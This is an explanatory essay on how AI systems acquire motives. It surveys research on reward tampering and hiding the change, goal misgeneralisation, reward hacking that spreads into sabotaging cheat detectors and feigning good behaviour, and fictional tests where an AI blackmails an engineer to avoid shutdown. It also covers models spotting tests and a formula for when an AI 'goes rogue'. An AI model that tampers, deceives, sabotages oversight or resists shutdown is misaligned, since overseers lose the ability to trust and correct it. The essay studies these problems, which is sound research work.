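Here π(a | s) is the probability that the program gave to the action, R is the reward, and α controls the size of the change. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A reward of 2 therefore strengthens the action twice as much as a reward of 1, and a negative reward weakens it. This works even if the program has no concept of reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more likely to put rubbish in bins.

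A robot that understood its reward signal might still not want it, just as many people know that cocaine would be rewarding and avoid it. They judge taking the drug by what they value now, like the present-value agent that turned down the experience machine. Pope similarly said in his AXRP interview that GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text accurately, but that this isn't normally one of its goals, if it has any.

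Much depends on what the system happens to try during training. If a program tampers with its reward in one attempt out of a million, the chance that it will do so at all in 10,000 attempts is about 1%, so training will probably have no tampering to strengthen. But the rate can be much higher. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery. When they then let it edit the code that calculated its reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 attempts. At the trained model's rate, it would tamper about 14 times in 10,000 attempts, and each time would probably earn a high reward.

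A system might also aim for reward without first encountering it by chance. If it knows that it is in training, it can work out what earns reward and do that, perhaps only to stop training from changing its other goals. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Turner's argument shows that wanting reward isn't automatic, but not how often trained systems will come to want it.

### Giving an AI human-like drives

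If children grow up kind because of their innate drives, developers could try to copy those drives. Byrnes considers this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that someone has worked out how to build an AI that learns the way the human brain does, and asks what its reward function should contain. Unless someone finds a better answer than anyone has now, he expects the AI to pursue its reward, or something loosely related, with complete indifference to people.

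Byrnes suggests starting from two human drives, which he calls *sympathy reward* and *approval reward*. Sympathy reward is the pleasure people take in a friend's happiness, and approval reward is the pleasure they take in believing that a friend thinks well of them. He would leave out the hostile versions of both, which people feel towards enemies.

He thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In people, the desire for approval counteracts this, because it develops into pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting what others want.

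It is unclear whether that pride would survive an extreme imbalance of power, and Byrnes argues both sides through a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because someone might catch them. Byrnes himself, when tempted to say something dishonest, pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could find lies that nobody would detect, or brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist answers that Byrnes is protecting his image of himself as an honest person, since he worries about being caught even in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet is happy to annoy people when he is sure he is right. People also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. Byrnes concludes that this kind of motive can survive an imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

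Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine: they admire people who do, or they already love wine. For an AI, he distrusts the route through admiration. An AI that enjoyed a particular person's approval would probably learn to *seem* honest, because seeming honest immediately earns approval and is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather make the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things, in the hope that it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty himself. He admits that the plan looks convoluted and that he is still unsure how the process works.

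The AI would also have to feel sympathy for the right things. People's innate detectors reliably lead them to care about their families but not about bacteria. A system with slightly different detectors might be indifferent to people or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Balancing the drives is also difficult, because too much sympathy leads back to the heroin and too little has no effect. Byrnes thinks the scenario he describes would probably end in human extinction anyway, and offers his ideas as a way to improve the odds. Companies don't build language models this way, so experiments on those models can't test his proposal directly.

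### Must safe motives be human-like?

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, thinks that AI systems may well have strange motives and that some of them could still be safe. He accepts that it would be disastrous for a superintelligence to reshape the world according to values that were even slightly wrong. But he argues that developers could aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist being shut down, rather than one they would trust to reshape the world. Such a system would need a strong aversion to certain actions, but it wouldn't need to share people's hopes for the distant future.

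He compares this to image recognition. Programs that recognise cats can make mistakes no person would make, which suggests they work in an alien way, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI could have odd reasons for refusing to seize power, as long as it refused whenever it had the opportunity.

Carlsmith lists four things that determine whether an AI would go rogue: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants power, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the act itself. In a simplified version, it goes rogue if

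p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S,

where p is its chance of success, A is what the power is worth to it, F is the cost of failure, I is its aversion to the act, and S is the worth of its best legitimate option. Let S = 5, A = 100, F = 50 and I = 60. With a 50% chance of success, going rogue scores 50 − 25 − 60 = −35, so the AI behaves. With a 90% chance it scores 90 − 5 − 60 = 25, so the AI goes rogue. Fear of failure fades as the AI becomes more powerful, which is Byrnes's pessimist's worry. If the AI wanted power much less, with A = 20, going rogue would score below zero even if success were certain. None of these quantities has to come from human-like feelings.

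This is a good reason to think that human-like values aren't strictly necessary. But developers may not be able to produce a strong enough aversion on purpose, or know that they had. An AI might also find a plan that achieves the same result without the specific acts it dislikes. Carlsmith acknowledges that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. He calls relying on such systems once they are smarter than people "extremely dangerous", and would use them only briefly, to help find something better.

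### When training leaves the goal open

Experiments can test the claim that good results in training don't determine what a system is trying to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully, but usually ran past the coin to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the program's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't.

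In another of their games, the program earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the program collected far more than it could use. It had come to treat keys as an end in themselves rather than a means of opening chests.

These results support the central claim of the evolution analogy. They also support Pope's view that the remedy is better training, since putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the program much more likely to go for it. But this works only for ambiguities that somebody has noticed. The program also started with no concept of a coin, whereas a language model already has a concept of honesty.

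### How cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit early and signal that it had passed its tests. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, and the detectors it produced were only 65% as effective as those from an ordinary model. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half its answers involved reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

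Ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked on tasks by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

The evolution analogy correctly predicts that rewarding one thing can produce unwanted motives. It doesn't explain why a sentence of permission makes so much difference, because natural selection involves no instructions about what its rewards mean. Childhood is a better comparison, since a child who is allowed to bluff at cards doesn't usually become a liar. The persona model explains the difference most directly, because a character who cheats against the rules is probably dishonest in other ways too, while one who cheats with permission needn't be. The researchers chose tasks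 they knew were vulnerable and taught the model how to cheat, so their figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such problems until something in the situation triggers them.

### How good behaviour spreads

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether good behaviour can spread in a similar way. They used fictional situations that tempted Anthropic's models to do wrong. In one, an AI discovers that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

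| Extra training | Share of tests in which it misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 3% |
| About three times as many of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on examples of an AI simply resisting temptation helped very little, even though that is exactly what the tests measure. Training on the advice worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples with one twenty-eighth of the text, although the user faced the dilemma in the advice, not the AI. It also improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests. Good reasoning in the answers seems to have been essential. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should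 think and behave, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. None of this text was about the test situations, but training on it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in the best case. Further training with rewards didn't undo the improvement.

This is the best evidence so far for the lifetime-learning analogy. It also resembles psychologists' finding that children tend to be more considerate if their parents explain how misbehaviour affects other people. But the model learned from the explanations without a parent or innate sympathy, so the result supports the persona model at least as much. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers about what it believed and what Claude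 believed, which suggests that it hadn't fully adopted the character.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating. They worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies may get different results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports different results. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in situations similar to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored much the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The disagreement may be due to the training that came after the documents. Anthropic used tasks about avoiding harm, which would tend to reinforce what the documents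 taught. The two experiments also used different documents and models.

### How soon values settle

Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe a way to follow a model's priorities during training. It relies on a theory of how people choose polite words. Someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star, but wants to be both honest and kind, tends to call it "not amazing". The theory scores each possible remark *u* by

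U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u),

where the three terms measure how informative the remark is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the impression the speaker wants to give. The weights ω show how much the speaker cares about each. Researchers can estimate them from the remarks a person or a model chooses.

Murthy, Qian and their colleagues trained two small language models with every combination of two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights generally changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a more persistent influence than the feedback or the method. This fits the idea that later training selects from what a model has already learned, and it loosely resembles the lasting influence of a child's temperament. But both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so the study can't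 separate the effects of reading human text from those of earlier feedback.

In a separate test of commercial models, an instruction to make someone feel good changed the models' priorities more drastically than similar instructions change people's. People still care about honesty when asked to be nice about a cake, for example. The models' priorities depended much more on the latest request, at least in this task.

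That is consistent with Lindsey's view in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and it finds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from people who can examine the models closely, and Lindsey also helped to write the persona model. He notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Both analogies are compatible with narrow learning. We would expect it from the evolution analogy, and people can also be kind at home and ruthless at work.

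### The situation nobody can rehearse

The two analogies differ most in what they imply about a system with enough power to do as it likes, and no experiment has tested such a system. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the difficulty to teaching a network to recognise forks. Most safety tests are like showing the network a new metal fork from a familiar angle, while letting a chatbot run the world would be more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table.

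Developers can at least simulate power, but a model may recognise the simulation. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The refusal might have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it thought the engineer was real.

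Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often considered a test's purpose respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore help to compare models even if the misbehaviour rates they give for each model are wrong. However, humans supervised all of that real use.

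Hubinger, whose 2019 paper helped make the evolution analogy influential, now thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that choosing between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person would be close, but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems.

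Researchers could partly test which motive a model has by varying how likely it thinks it is that anyone will find out what it does. If it behaves well only from fear of being caught, its conduct should get steadily worse as that chance falls, but if it has something like Byrnes's pride in honesty, its conduct should hardly change. Researchers would have to convince the model that nobody was watching, which is harder if the model suspects a test.
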